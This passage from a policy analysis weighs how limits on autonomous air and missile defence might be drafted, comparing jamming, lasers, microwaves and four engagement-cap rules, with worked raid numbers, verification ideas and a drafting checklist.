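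This reply is right about the technology but not entirely reassuring. If the countermeasures work, the defence gives little protection against those rivals. Faster missiles also put pressure on the defender to automate the rest of the decision, and weapons aimed at satellites add to the entanglement that Acton describes. Russian planners can't assume that every countermeasure will work, and American planners face the same uncertainty about the interceptors.

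The best case for these defences is that they give leaders time and options in a crisis, as the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues. A speaker in CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* makes the same point about "decision space". A president who expects a small attack to fail can find out what it was before deciding on a reply. But in the boost phase, the president gets the extra minutes only because an autonomous system has already fired over another country. A rival that fears for its own ability to retaliate may also feel that it has less time.

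### What an exemption should cover

A clause for nuclear-related sites and strategic missiles could read:

The exemption covers interception of any weapon heading for a nuclear-related site or another listed asset, whatever its warhead. It does not cover a ballistic missile whose engines are still burning, or an intercontinental missile in space. A person must approve each engagement of these missiles, unless the head of government has authorised automatic fire for a named launch area, a fixed period and a fixed number of engagements. No interception may by itself raise the alert level of nuclear forces or start a counterattack.

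The first sentence allows full automatic defence of early-warning radars and bomber bases, and it means the crew does not have to guess what warheads incoming missiles carry. The usual conditions on airspace and wreckage still apply. Israel's and Turkey's allies could keep intercepting regional missiles in space, because those missiles are not intercontinental and have only a few minutes left to fly.

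Requiring an officer to approve the interception of an intercontinental missile in space adds little delay, since a 15-second approval takes up about 1 percent of a 20- to 30-minute flight. The officer should also have to confirm that someone is warning any country whose radars will detect the interceptors.

Boost-phase interceptors would often be unable to fire in time if each shot needed approval, so a government that builds them will authorise their use in advance. The authorisation should name a launch area as small as the threat allows, exclude announced space launches, and lapse unless the head of government renews it. A surprise attack could still come when no authorisation is in force, although midcourse defences would have 20 minutes or more to respond. A government that found this too risky could keep a standing authorisation for North Korea, limited to perhaps ten engagements.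 A standing authorisation for the silo fields of China or Russia would be much harder to justify, because a mistaken shot at a test launch could look like the start of a war, and ten engagements would stop very little of a real attack.

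## When jamming, lasers and microwaves can replace interceptors

Every missile that a defence fires comes down somewhere, and in 2022 one killed two people in Poland. Jamming, lasers and microwaves avoid that danger, so a drafter might exempt these non-kinetic defences from the cap first and keep tighter conditions on missiles. The U.S. directive similarly exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment from senior review. This ranking makes sense only if the non-kinetic defences can stop the weapons in a real raid and actually do less harm than missiles.

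The term "non-kinetic" is too loose to use in the rule itself. A U.S. Navy budget document quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Shipboard Lasers* (2026) applies it to lasers meant to defeat cruise missiles, but a laser that burns through a wing brings down the aircraft, as a shell would. The rule should name jamming, lasers and microwaves separately because they fail against different targets.

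### Jamming and false navigation signals

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a drone listens to, either for commands from its pilot or for satellite navigation. Navigation signals are easy to drown out because the satellites are about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals reach the ground with a power of only about 10⁻¹⁶ watts. If a jammer transmits *P* watts equally in all directions, a simple antenna *d* metres away picks up roughly

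*P* × (λ/4π*d*)²

where λ is the wavelength, about 0.19 metres for GPS. A 10-watt jammer 20 kilometres away therefore delivers about 6 × 10⁻¹² watts, more than 50,000 times as much as the satellite.

A spoofer transmits false navigation signals instead of noise. If the signals cause a drone to calculate its position as 500 metres east of where it really is, it steers 500 metres west to correct the apparent error. Jamming and spoofing use no ammunition and can affect every drone in an area at once, which makes them attractive against a saturation attack.

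Neither works on a weapon that needs no outside signal. Some short-range drones trail an optical fibre back to the pilot, and others find the target with a camera. Ballistic missiles can steer by inertial navigation, which calculates position from the missile's own accelerations. Drones that use satellites may carry antennas that cancel signals from particular directions. An antenna with eight elements can cancel signals from up to seven directions, so the defender needs an eighth jammer in a different place.

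A jammed drone may also continue on inertial navigation, which becomes less accurate with distance. If the error is 1 percent of the distance flown and jamming starts 20 kilometres out, the drone lands about 200 metres from its target. That could save a radar or a fuel tank, but in a city the drone would just hit a different building.

The Ukrainian Air Force's figures suggest that jamming stops many drones, but they don't show how many. For the night of 8–9 June 2025, the air force counted 479 drones and reported 277 as shot down and another 183, or 38 percent of the raid, as jammed or lost from radar. Those 183 may include decoys that ran out of fuel, drones that crashed because of a fault and drones that flew on undetected. If these account for half of the 183, jamming stopped only about 19 percent of the raid. The air force's count for 1 April 2026 combined jammed and destroyed drones,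 so it can't be used to calculate the share that were jammed.

### What one laser can handle

A laser weapon holds a beam on one spot until the wing, engine or sensor there fails. The beam arrives almost instantly and can follow a target that swerves. The Congressional Research Service puts the cost at under $10 a shot, and a ship's laser can keep firing as long as the ship can generate electricity. But rain or fog can stop the beam, and the laser can't reach anything behind a hill or below the horizon.

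The beam also heats the air it passes through, which spreads the beam out and weakens it. This effect, called thermal blooming, is worst when a target flies straight at the laser, because the beam then stays in the same column of air. Most tests have used targets that fly across the laser's field of view, but a drone attacking the laser or the building next to it would fly straight in.

If a laser needs five seconds to disable a drone and two to aim at the next, it can handle between eight and nine drones a minute. Two seconds may be optimistic, since the Congressional Research Service says re-aiming takes "several". If re-aiming takes five seconds, the rate falls to six a minute.

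Lasers' short range is a tighter limit. The Navy expects ranges of about one mile at first and perhaps a few miles eventually. The table shows how many targets one laser can defeat before they arrive, if they all come within range at the same time.

| Incoming weapon | Time to cover the last 3 km | Stopped, at 5 + 2 seconds each | Stopped, at 5 + 5 seconds each | Stopped with a 10 km reach, at 5 + 2 seconds |
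|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drone, 150 km/h | 72 seconds | 10 | 7 | 34 |
| Jet drone, 500 km/h | 22 seconds | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Cruise missile, 900 km/h | 12 seconds | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The figures in the last column are optimistic, because a beam weakens with distance and so needs longer on distant targets. If 50 slow drones headed for one site and arrived within 30 seconds of each other, a laser with a 3-kilometre reach would have 102 seconds between the first coming within reach and the last arriving, enough to stop 14 of them. Stopping all 50 would take four lasers and clear weather.

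The laser's short reach helps a drafter because it leaves time for human approval. If radar detects slow drones 40 kilometres away, an officer has almost 15 minutes before the laser can fire at them, enough to approve all 50 at 15 seconds each. For jet drones the officer has about four and a half minutes, enough for 17 approvals, and one laser could stop only three of the drones. So a laser needs an exemption mainly against weapons that appear late, such as small drones launched from a truck nearby.

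### What the lasers have done so far

Israel's military received its first Iron Beam in December 2025, but the system was still not operational in August 2026, according to *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline* (Zomer, 2026). The chairman of Rafael, its maker, had predicted that the remaining work would take several days. Iron Beam is intended to intercept drones, mortar shells and non-ballistic missiles up to about 10 kilometres away. The defence ministry had not ordered any more systems.

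Britain's DragonFire, a 50-kilowatt laser, has shot down drones that can fly at up to 650 kilometres an hour, according to the UK Government's *Boost for Armed Forces as new laser weapon takes down high-speed drones*. The November 2025 announcement does not give the drones' actual speed, number or distance from the laser. Janes reports that the Royal Navy has two units on order. Naval Technology reported in July 2026 that a minister had given no date for fitting DragonFire to ships, but *UK Eyes Ground-Based Role for DragonFire Laser Weapon After Counter-Drone Naval Trials* (Servaes, 2026) still gave the date as 2027 in November 2026.

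The U.S. Navy has one HELIOS, a 60-kilowatt laser on the destroyer Preble. It shot down at least one drone in a 2024 test and, by its maker's count, four in a later one, according to TWZ's *USS Preble Used HELIOS Laser To Zap Four Drones In Expanding Testing*. The Navy's budget request lists HELIOS as a research asset, TWZ reports. Another laser, ODIN, is on seven or eight other destroyers (sources differ), but it only dazzles a drone's cameras.

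The U.S. military has used a laser more regularly on the Mexican border, where it brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks from 25 August 2026, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. That is about one a day, so it doesn't show how the laser would perform against many drones attacking at once. The Army also signed a $464.8 million production contract for lasers, according to Lawrence (2026), *Army awards AeroVironment nearly $500M contract for laser weapons*. In Ukraine, a locally made laser has reportedly shot down a Russian jet drone for the first time. INSS's *A Breakthrough for Air Defense* attributes this claim to a media report citing an adviser to the president.

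These results show that lasers can destroy drones, including some fast ones, but none involves a laser facing dozens at once. The low price per shot is also misleading because it excludes the price of the laser. The Navy estimated in 2021 that a 60-kilowatt ship laser would cost about $100 million in limited quantities. Even a $6 million laser that shot down 100 drones in its lifetime would cost $60,000 per drone, about the price of a Shahed.

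### Microwaves

A high-power microwave weapon emits a short, intense burst of radio waves, which drives currents through a drone's wiring and disrupts or burns out its electronics. This works even if the drone isn't receiving a signal, so microwaves can stop fibre-guided and fully autonomous drones that jamming can't. The beam can also cover several drones at once. A beam 10 degrees wide is about 175 metres across at one kilometre.

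Range is again the main weakness. The power that reaches each square metre falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the range takes four times the power. Britain's defence ministry announced in April 2025 that soldiers with a truck-mounted weapon of this kind, with a range of up to one kilometre, had defeated more than 100 drones in trials, including two swarms in one engagement. A slow drone covers one kilometre in 24 seconds and a jet drone in about seven. A slow drone disabled at a height of 400 metres would travel roughly another 370 metres forward before it hit the ground, probably with its warhead intact. Metal shielding around the electronics can protect a drone, but it adds weight.

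Epirus, the American maker of Leonidas, says that its weapon disabled 49 drones with a single pulse in a 2025 demonstration. That would be far beyond any laser, but companies choose the conditions of their own demonstrations. The Pentagon has picked Leonidas and three lasers for a pilot programme at U.S. bases (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*). According to Janes, Brigadier General Matt Ross, who runs the task force behind the pilot, told reporters in August that the science works for several systems but that the forces still have to learn how to use them in operations. The pilot will run for a year and may soon give drafters better evidence than Epirus's claim.

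A microwave burst hits all electronics in its beam, whoever owns them, and could disable the defender's own interceptor drones. A clinic two kilometres away in the same direction would receive a quarter of the power that reaches a drone at one kilometre. Whether that did any damage would depend on the equipment and the building, and the defender would have to measure the effect beforehand.

### Whether these means escalate less

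The claim that lasers and microwaves carry a lower risk of escalation is strongest with regard to falling debris. These weapons leave none of the defender's own ordnance on the ground, as Scanlon points out, and they cannot send a stray missile into a neighbouring village. The enemy's drone still falls somewhere, however. An interceptor that bursts next to a drone may set off its warhead in the air, while jamming and microwaves usually leave the warhead live.

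Jamming is much harder to keep inside a border, as the Ukrainian drones that strayed into Latvia suggest. Spoofing carries the same risk, because a diverted drone still has to fly somewhere.

The signals also reach airliners. An aircraft at 10,000 metres has a direct line to transmitters on the ground up to about 410 kilometres away. The signal from a 1-kilowatt jammer 200 kilometres away would be as strong as that from the 10-watt jammer at 20 kilometres, although an airliner's fuselage partly shields the antennas on top of it. Landing at Tartu, in Estonia, depended on satellite navigation, so Finnair stopped flying there for a month in spring 2024 after interference forced two flights to turn back. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and other flight staff, estimated that false signals affected about 1,500 flights a day by August 2024, up from 300 in January.

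Pilots who lose satellite navigation to jamming can usually fall back on inertial navigation and ground beacons. Jamming is more dangerous when the defence is also firing missiles in the same area. It can cut off an airliner's position broadcast, as happened to Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, and missile crews lose one of the few signs that the aircraft is civilian. An exemption that let software jam freely could therefore make automatic missile fire more dangerous.

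Military lasers have also raised concerns about air traffic. On the night of 10 February 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso, Texas, but reopened it within hours. The Trump administration blamed the closure on drones flown by Mexican cartels. According to DW, officials who spoke anonymously said that the FAA feared a military laser could endanger air traffic, and that the Army had gone ahead with the laser before a meeting on the subject planned for 20 February.

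Accounts differ on what the laser hit. An official told NPR (2026) that border officers had used it to shoot down a suspected cartel drone. A source in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) said the target was a balloon, while Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the laser hit no target. The same Associated Press report describes a second firing about two weeks later, when the military shot down a drone belonging to the U.S. border agency and the FAA closed more airspace.

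The laser most likely caused the closure, since several outlets heard this from officials and the FAA responded to the second firing in the same way. No report says that either beam endangered an aircraft. After watching demonstrations in March, the FAA (2026) concluded that the system posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft with proper controls in place. That assessment is reassuring about single shots over a quiet border, with time to coordinate, but it doesn't cover a battery that fires at a new target every seven seconds. The second incident also shows that using a laser doesn't prevent mistaken identity.

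A laser beam that misses its target continues in a straight line. If the target is a drone 3 kilometres away and 500 metres up, the beam reaches the cruising height of airliners about 60 kilometres away. The air that has to be clear is therefore a long, thin line that changes direction with every new target. The Congressional Research Service warns that beams of the kind the Navy is developing can permanently blind people at much greater distances than they can damage equipment. The protocol on blinding lasers offers little protection, because it prohibits lasers designed to blind but does not cover blinding as a side effect.

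A beam can also damage a satellite. This is unlikely to happen by chance, but if the satellite watched for nuclear missiles, its owner might not believe the damage was an accident.

### Where a wider exemption makes sense

An engagement cap does not suit jamming or microwaves, because one transmission can affect fifty drones that nobody selected individually. A rule could instead limit the transmission's power, direction and duration. Well inside a country, software could jam the control links of small drones around a defended site without human approval, because the signal has to carry only a few kilometres. Jamming or spoofing satellite navigation reaches much further, so near a border or a busy air route a person should approve it, after air traffic controllers have agreed how to warn pilots.

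Microwaves should have a broad exemption against groups of small drones at military sites, if the defender has cleared the airspace and checked what lies in the beam's path. Lasers need a narrower exemption and can share the one for interception, provided the software holds fire while an aircraft or a listed satellite is in line with the target.

A drafter could also require a defence to try gentler means, such as jamming, before firing interceptors. If it takes 20 seconds to see whether jamming has turned a weapon away, that uses about 2 percent of the warning time for a slow drone detected at 40 kilometres, but an eighth for a cruise missile detected at the same distance. The requirement should therefore apply only to slow drones, and only where a diverted drone would come down on empty ground.

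Jamming, lasers and microwaves cannot replace interceptors against ballistic missiles. These missiles can reach their targets despite jamming, and they are not among the planned targets of the Iron Beam laser. A microwave weapon might reach one only in its last kilometre, which a missile falling at 2,000 metres a second crosses in half a second. A rule that exempted only jamming, lasers and microwaves would still cap the interceptors a city needs against these missiles.

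## Choosing and testing a cap

Once a government has settled what counts as interception and where it may happen, it still has to decide how much a system may do before a person steps in. There are four broad designs:

- Rule A puts one cap on everything the system fires at.
- Rule B exempts anything the system's owner calls defensive.
- Rule C is an asymmetric cap. The system may intercept any number of uncrewed weapons heading into a defended zone, but a person must approve all outward force.
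- Rule D is rule C with a budget of interceptions. When the budget runs out, a person must renew it before the system can fire by itself again.

### Who has proposed them

The closest proposal to rule A is the ICRC's request in Geneva for a limit on the number of engagements, with no exception for air defence. The ICRC (2026) argues that commanders must judge in advance whether every strike an autonomous weapon might carry out, anywhere and at any time while it is active, would be lawful, and that they can do this only under strict limits. This argument is stronger for capping a drone that hunts vehicles across a province than for capping a battery at an airfield, which faces only a few kinds of target even when it faces many at once. The numbers for rule A below are invented.

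Hardly anyone explicitly argues for rule B, but loose wording can produce it. *Stopping Killer Robots* (Sauer, 2016) classes Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome as "automatic" and sets them apart from the debate on autonomous weapons because they are fixed in place or mounted on ships or trailers, fire at objects and not people, and repeat preprogrammed actions within tight limits. A clause that exempted "automatic defensive systems" without stating those limits would be rule B. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) carries a similar risk because it sorts systems by how their owner intends to use them. But it requires officials to document that classification before development and again before fielding, and commanders to get specific approval before using an exempt system in a way other than intended.

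Rule C is based on a proposal in Gubrud and Altmann (2013), *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, to ban autonomous weapons but exempt defences against projectiles that arrive too fast for a human decision. These defences would have to operate under human supervision and protect a place or vehicle with people in it. Where there is time, the machine would also have to hold its fire so that a person could decide. Rule C leaves out this duty to wait, because waiting can use up the time for a second shot. If each shot hits 80 percent of the time, one shot at each of 300 incoming weapons leaves 60 of them in the air, and a second shot at those leaves 12.

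Zając's *Beyond Deadlock* suggests a related fallback, in which states pledge not to use autonomous weapons first. Unlike rule C, which depends on what the system is shooting at, this pledge depends on who used autonomous weapons first. It would stop restricting outward force as soon as the enemy had used one, and each side would probably say the other had.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) describes a version of rule C for computer networks. Its hypothetical defensive AI may not disrupt or destroy anything outside its owner's networks, logs every action and has a kill switch. By the paper's own scoring, people keep enough control over this system unless its targets are wholly civilian. But three independent raters all scored it below the threshold for enough control. Reasonable people may disagree just as much about whether rule C leaves enough human control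 over air defence.

Armed forces already behave roughly as rule C would require. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) finds that they generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and that an operator supervises almost all of these weapons. Rule C would mainly restrict attacks on radars and ships and the use of newer "offensive" systems that worry the ICRC, such as loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. Rule C would be a real change of policy for the United States. As War on the Rocks points out, the U.S. directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, so officials can approve one for attack.

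Rule D is new, and no one is known to have proposed it. It borrows Norway's idea of reauthorization and the directive's requirement that a system stop or obtain operator input when it cannot finish an engagement as intended. It adds a numerical cap, which neither of them has.

### One raid under the four rules

Suppose that 300 uncrewed weapons arrive over 20 minutes, at a steady 15 a minute. The defence has plenty of interceptors, fires once at each weapon and never misses, and controllers have cleared the airspace. Under rule A, the system may carry out 50 engagements by itself, while an officer approves four more a minute throughout the raid. The defence engages

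50 + (4 × 20) = 130

weapons, and the other 170 get through. If the officer starts approving only after the system has used up its 50, the total falls to about 117.

Under rules B and C, the defence engages all 300. Under rule D, a budget of 200 runs out after about 13 minutes. If the officer then takes 30 seconds to renew it, 7 or 8 weapons arrive during the pause. The defence may still stop some of these. The system can catch up after the pause against slow drones that the radar detected 40 kilometres away, if it can fire more than 15 times a minute, but ballistic missiles would probably get through.

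The rules also differ in how they treat launchers. Suppose the radars trace 12 launch points across the border during the raid. Under rule A, strikes on launchers and interceptions count toward the same cap of 50 engagements, so a system that struck all 12 launchers by itself would let 182 incoming weapons through instead of 170. When there was no raid, the same cap would let it attack 50 targets across the border without anyone's approval. Under rule B, it could strike all 12 launchers if its owner called the strikes defensive. Under rules C and D, an officer would have to approve each strike. Approving all 12 would take three minutes, which the officer would have time to do because the interceptions need no approval.

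The next table shows how many incoming weapons the defence fails to engage when one assumption changes. The figures for rule D are for a case in which nobody approves single engagements during a renewal.

| Change | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 0 | 0 | 7 or 8 |
| 100 weapons in 20 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 600 weapons in 20 minutes | 470 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Four officers approve 16 a minute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 or 8 |
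| No officer is in contact | 250 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The defence has only 120 interceptors | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| The airspace is open, and 120 of the weapons fly like aircraft | 170 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Rule A's results change the most from test to test. It does much worse than the other rules in the original raid but as well as they do against 100 weapons, and with four officers it does slightly better than rule D. It also does no worse than the others when interceptors run out first. Rule A is weak against dense salvos, but it might do no harm against an evenly spread drone raid, since the largest drone raids of 2026 averaged about two objects a minute across a whole country.

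Rule B beats rule C only in the last row. In that row, rule C requires a person to check the 120 doubtful objects, but the officer has time to check only 80. Under rule B, the system fires at all 120, including any airliner among them.

The comparison changes again if the equipment is faulty. Suppose a misaligned radar causes one engagement in 50 to hit a wrong target, such as a friendly jet. In a full raid, rules B and C would produce an average of six such mistakes. Rule D would produce four before the budget ran out and a person reviewed the situation. Rule A would produce one in its 50 autonomous engagements, plus one or two more if the officer approved the other 80 using the same faulty radar. A government that expected frequent faults and small raids could reasonably prefer rule A.

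### Setting the budget

The pause under rule D is avoidable. The system can request renewal before the budget runs out, when the number of engagements left equals

peak arrival rate × time needed to decide

If weapons arrive at 15 a minute and the officer takes 30 seconds to decide, the system needs about 8 engagements in reserve. Weapons in real raids arrive in bunches, so a reserve of 50 is safer, based on Welsch's figure of up to 50 drones within 30 seconds in intense waves. With a budget of 200, the request would then come after 150 engagements. At the steady rate, that is ten minutes into the raid, and the officer would have more than three minutes to answer.

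This also sets a lower limit on the budget. With a budget of 50, a request that has to come when 50 engagements remain would come before the first shot, when there is nothing to check. If the request came only when the budget ran out, a person would check the system early, after little more than three minutes, but the raid would include five pauses, and 37 or 38 weapons would arrive during them.

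The rule also has to cover the case where nobody answers. If the system stops intercepting, 100 weapons get through in the example, and the enemy has a good reason to jam the link to the officer. If it keeps intercepting, rule D becomes rule C while the link is down. That seems less dangerous, since the system still can't fire outward. A drafter could reduce the danger further by allowing the system to continue only against weapons on course for a listed asset.

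### Whether offence and defence can be told apart

The most basic objection to rules C and D is that they rely on a distinction between defensive and offensive weapons that may not exist. The classic analysis is Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis asked whether defending is easier than attacking, and whether defensive weapons and policies look different from offensive ones. States can protect themselves without alarming others if both are true, but if neither is, even states that want only safety may end up in an arms race or a war.

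Jervis thought that offensive and defensive weapons could sometimes be distinguished, but that a weapon's role often depends on the situation. One of his examples was air defence. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 depended on air defences that covered the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft weapons seem purely defensive because they have to wait for the enemy to come to them.

This is a strong argument against any rule that exempts "defensive weapons", such as rule B. It is weaker against rule C, which exempts individual shots rather than weapons. Egypt fired its missiles at piloted Israeli jets, so rule C would have required a person to approve each shot. A modern army advancing under cover of its air defences would also face drones and missiles, and rule C exempts shots at those inside a defended zone. The exemption would support that army's offensive if the zones move with it, but not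 if they surround listed, fixed places at home, because batteries that move forward with the troops would then need approval for every shot.

A rule that classifies shots still leaves some hard cases, but it can be useful if they are few and the drafter says how to treat them.

### Whether a strong defence encourages attack

A government that expects 170 weapons to get through in retaliation has more reason to avoid a war than one that expects 8, so an aggressor would prefer rule C for the same reason a defender would. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) mentions better defensive weapons among the developments that made Cold War deterrence unstable and led to arms control.

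The objection is partly right, but a cap is a poor remedy. The protection comes from the interceptors, and the cap only determines whether their owner may use them at full speed. A government planning an attack would lift its cap first, so the cap would restrict only governments that weren't planning one, and they would lose the 170. Rule C doesn't prevent a deliberate war either, since the person who has to approve outward force can approve it. States that fear each other's defences would do better to limit the number of interceptors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for defences against nuclear missiles in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

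### Whether rivals can verify a cap

Arms control has usually relied on things inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though only one was banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable method exists for AI systems. Fujimoto and Benz also draw a parallel with the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification regime after decades of negotiation, partly because so much of the research has both civilian and military uses.

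A cap is particularly easy to hide or change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can apparently carry out a whole mission alone. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Only policy and settings determine whether the drone attacks with or without that decision. The Department of Defense directive requires proof that forces can quickly reprogram an autonomous weapon to correct unintended behaviour, which means they could raise a cap just as quickly.

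Gubrud and Altmann accept that inspectors can't prove the absence of an autonomous option in software. They propose checking afterwards whether a person ordered each shot:

1. The control station records what the operator saw and did just before giving the order to fire.
2. A sealed device computes a "hash" of that record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters even one bit of the record. It stores the hash with the time of the order.
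3. The station sends the code to a second sealed device on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes, while the state keeps the records themselves.
5. If someone questions a particular shot, the state produces the record and the inspectors check it against the code.

Gubrud and Altmann call the devices "glass boxes" because everyone would know how they work. Inspectors could adapt the scheme to a cap by counting the shots that have no earlier order from a person. The example raid would produce 300 such shots under rule C. Inspectors could not tell from the codes alone whether each shot was an interception, so the state would also have to let them open some of the records. Suppose that 6 of the 300 shots were strikes on launchers. Inspectors who opened 30 records at random would have a 47 percent chance of finding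 at least one of the six, and opening 100 would raise the chance to 91 percent.

The scheme has two large gaps. A state could keep undeclared weapons that lack the devices, and it could remove every limit on the first day of a war, before any inspection. A government may also refuse to open records that reveal how well its radars work.

Rule C is easier to check from outside than a numerical cap, because the other side can see where outward force lands. If a state's guns repeatedly hit launchers across the border within seconds of their firing, its neighbour has good reason to suspect that no person is deciding to fire back. The neighbour has no similar way to tell whether a battery stopped to renew its budget after 200 interceptions or carried on to 300.

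A cap can be worth having even if nobody else can verify it. In the hypothetical duel between two armies that return fire automatically, a cap on one side was enough to stop the exchange, and the government that adopted it benefited whether or not the other side knew about it. Verification matters more when a government accepts a cap only if its rival does too.

### Whether an officer would ever refuse

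An officer who has to renew a budget during a missile attack may approve it every time. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* warns of automation bias, people's tendency to rely on a computer's guidance even when it is wrong. The officer also knows that refusing could leave a city undefended.

People sometimes overrule a machine. Fujimoto and Benz recount the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computers reported five incoming American missiles in September 1983. Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm; sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellites. But he is famous because the case was exceptional, and an officer in a real raid would also have plenty of evidence that most of the targets were genuine.

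The objection is therefore probably right about most renewals, so the case for keeping the check depends on how much it hinders the defence. Suppose that one raid in 100 involves a serious fault and that officers notice it one time in four. Renewal then stops a faulty system once in 400 raids. If each raid includes a 30-second pause in which 7.5 weapons arrive on average, the defence is not free to engage 3,000 weapons for each faulty system stopped, which is far too many to justify the check. If the request comes early enough to avoid the pause, renewal barely hinders the defence, and even a check that fails three times out of four is worth keeping.

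A better-designed request would also make the officer more likely to notice a problem. The officer should be outside the battery, have information that its crew lacks, and have choices other than yes and no. An officer who would never stop the defence altogether might still approve 50 more engagements instead of 200, or stop automatic fire in the one direction where something looks wrong.

### Testing the rule in simulated raids

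The comparison above depends on how many engagements an officer can properly approve in a minute and how long a considered renewal takes, and no government appears to have published either number. An exercise can measure both by having the same crews face the same simulated raid under each rule, first with the incoming weapons spread evenly and then with them bunched.

The Department of Defense directive already requires realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, and further testing when the software changes. The Belfer Center recommends stress tests in simulated combat and continued monitoring after forces receive a system. Neither explains how to test a cap. In such a test, the team playing the enemy should know the rule and try to exploit it, for instance by sending decoys to use up the budget or by jamming the link just before a renewal.

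The organisers should record leakers, wrongful engagements and unapproved outward strikes separately, because a system that never fired would have a perfect record on the last two. To avoid rewarding this, the directive defines the aim as an acceptable level of risk rather than the lowest level a force could reach by never engaging targets.

Some exercises should include a fault that ought to make the officer refuse or restrict the renewal, such as a misaligned radar or an airliner that controllers have missed. If officers approve a full renewal in all of 20 such exercises, the organisers can be 95 percent confident that officers would catch fewer than 14 percent of similar faults. The government should then redesign the request or drop the budget and use rule C. Even a good result may overstate how many faults officers would catch in real operations, because people in an exercise expect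 tricks. Most exercises should therefore have no planted fault, and nobody should tell the crews which ones do.

### A drafting checklist

Even after a government has picked a rule, it still has to decide how long a person's approval of outward force lasts. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one. The rule could say that approval to attack a group lapses when the group breaks up or after a fixed time, whichever comes first.

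A cap also needs a procedure for suspending it in an emergency, since commanders may otherwise ignore the cap. U.S. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy secretary of defense waive its senior review in cases of urgent military need, but it sets no date for a waiver to lapse. Any waiver of a cap should have an end date.

The settings in the last column suit rule D and the example raid. They are starting points for an exercise, and a real defence would need its own settings.

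| Item | What the rule has to specify | Example setting |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Whether the cap counts decisions, targets or shots, and for which launcher, battery or network | One decision against one target, across the whole network, with a fresh identification before a second shot |
| Protected assets | Which places the system may defend automatically, and how far out | Listed fixed sites, with a radius based on the time the defence needs |
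| Excluded targets | What the system may never engage without a person | People, anything with a crew, and all launchers, radars and bases |
| Trigger | Who switches on automatic fire, and on what evidence | The officer in charge, once a raid is under way and controllers have accounted for every aircraft |
| Expiry | When the permission ends | After 200 interceptions or 30 minutes, whichever comes first |
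| Renewal | Who decides, how early the request comes, and what happens if nobody answers | An officer outside the battery, when 50 interceptions remain. If the link is down, the system continues only against weapons on course for a listed asset |
| Logging | What the system records, and who can check it | Every target's track, every shot and what the officer saw at each renewal, under a tamper-evident seal |
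| Notification | Whom to tell, and when | Higher command at each renewal, and the neighbouring government at once if an interceptor fails or heads for the border |
| Exercises | How often to test the rule, and what result would change it | Twice a year and after every software change, with a planted fault in one raid out of four |
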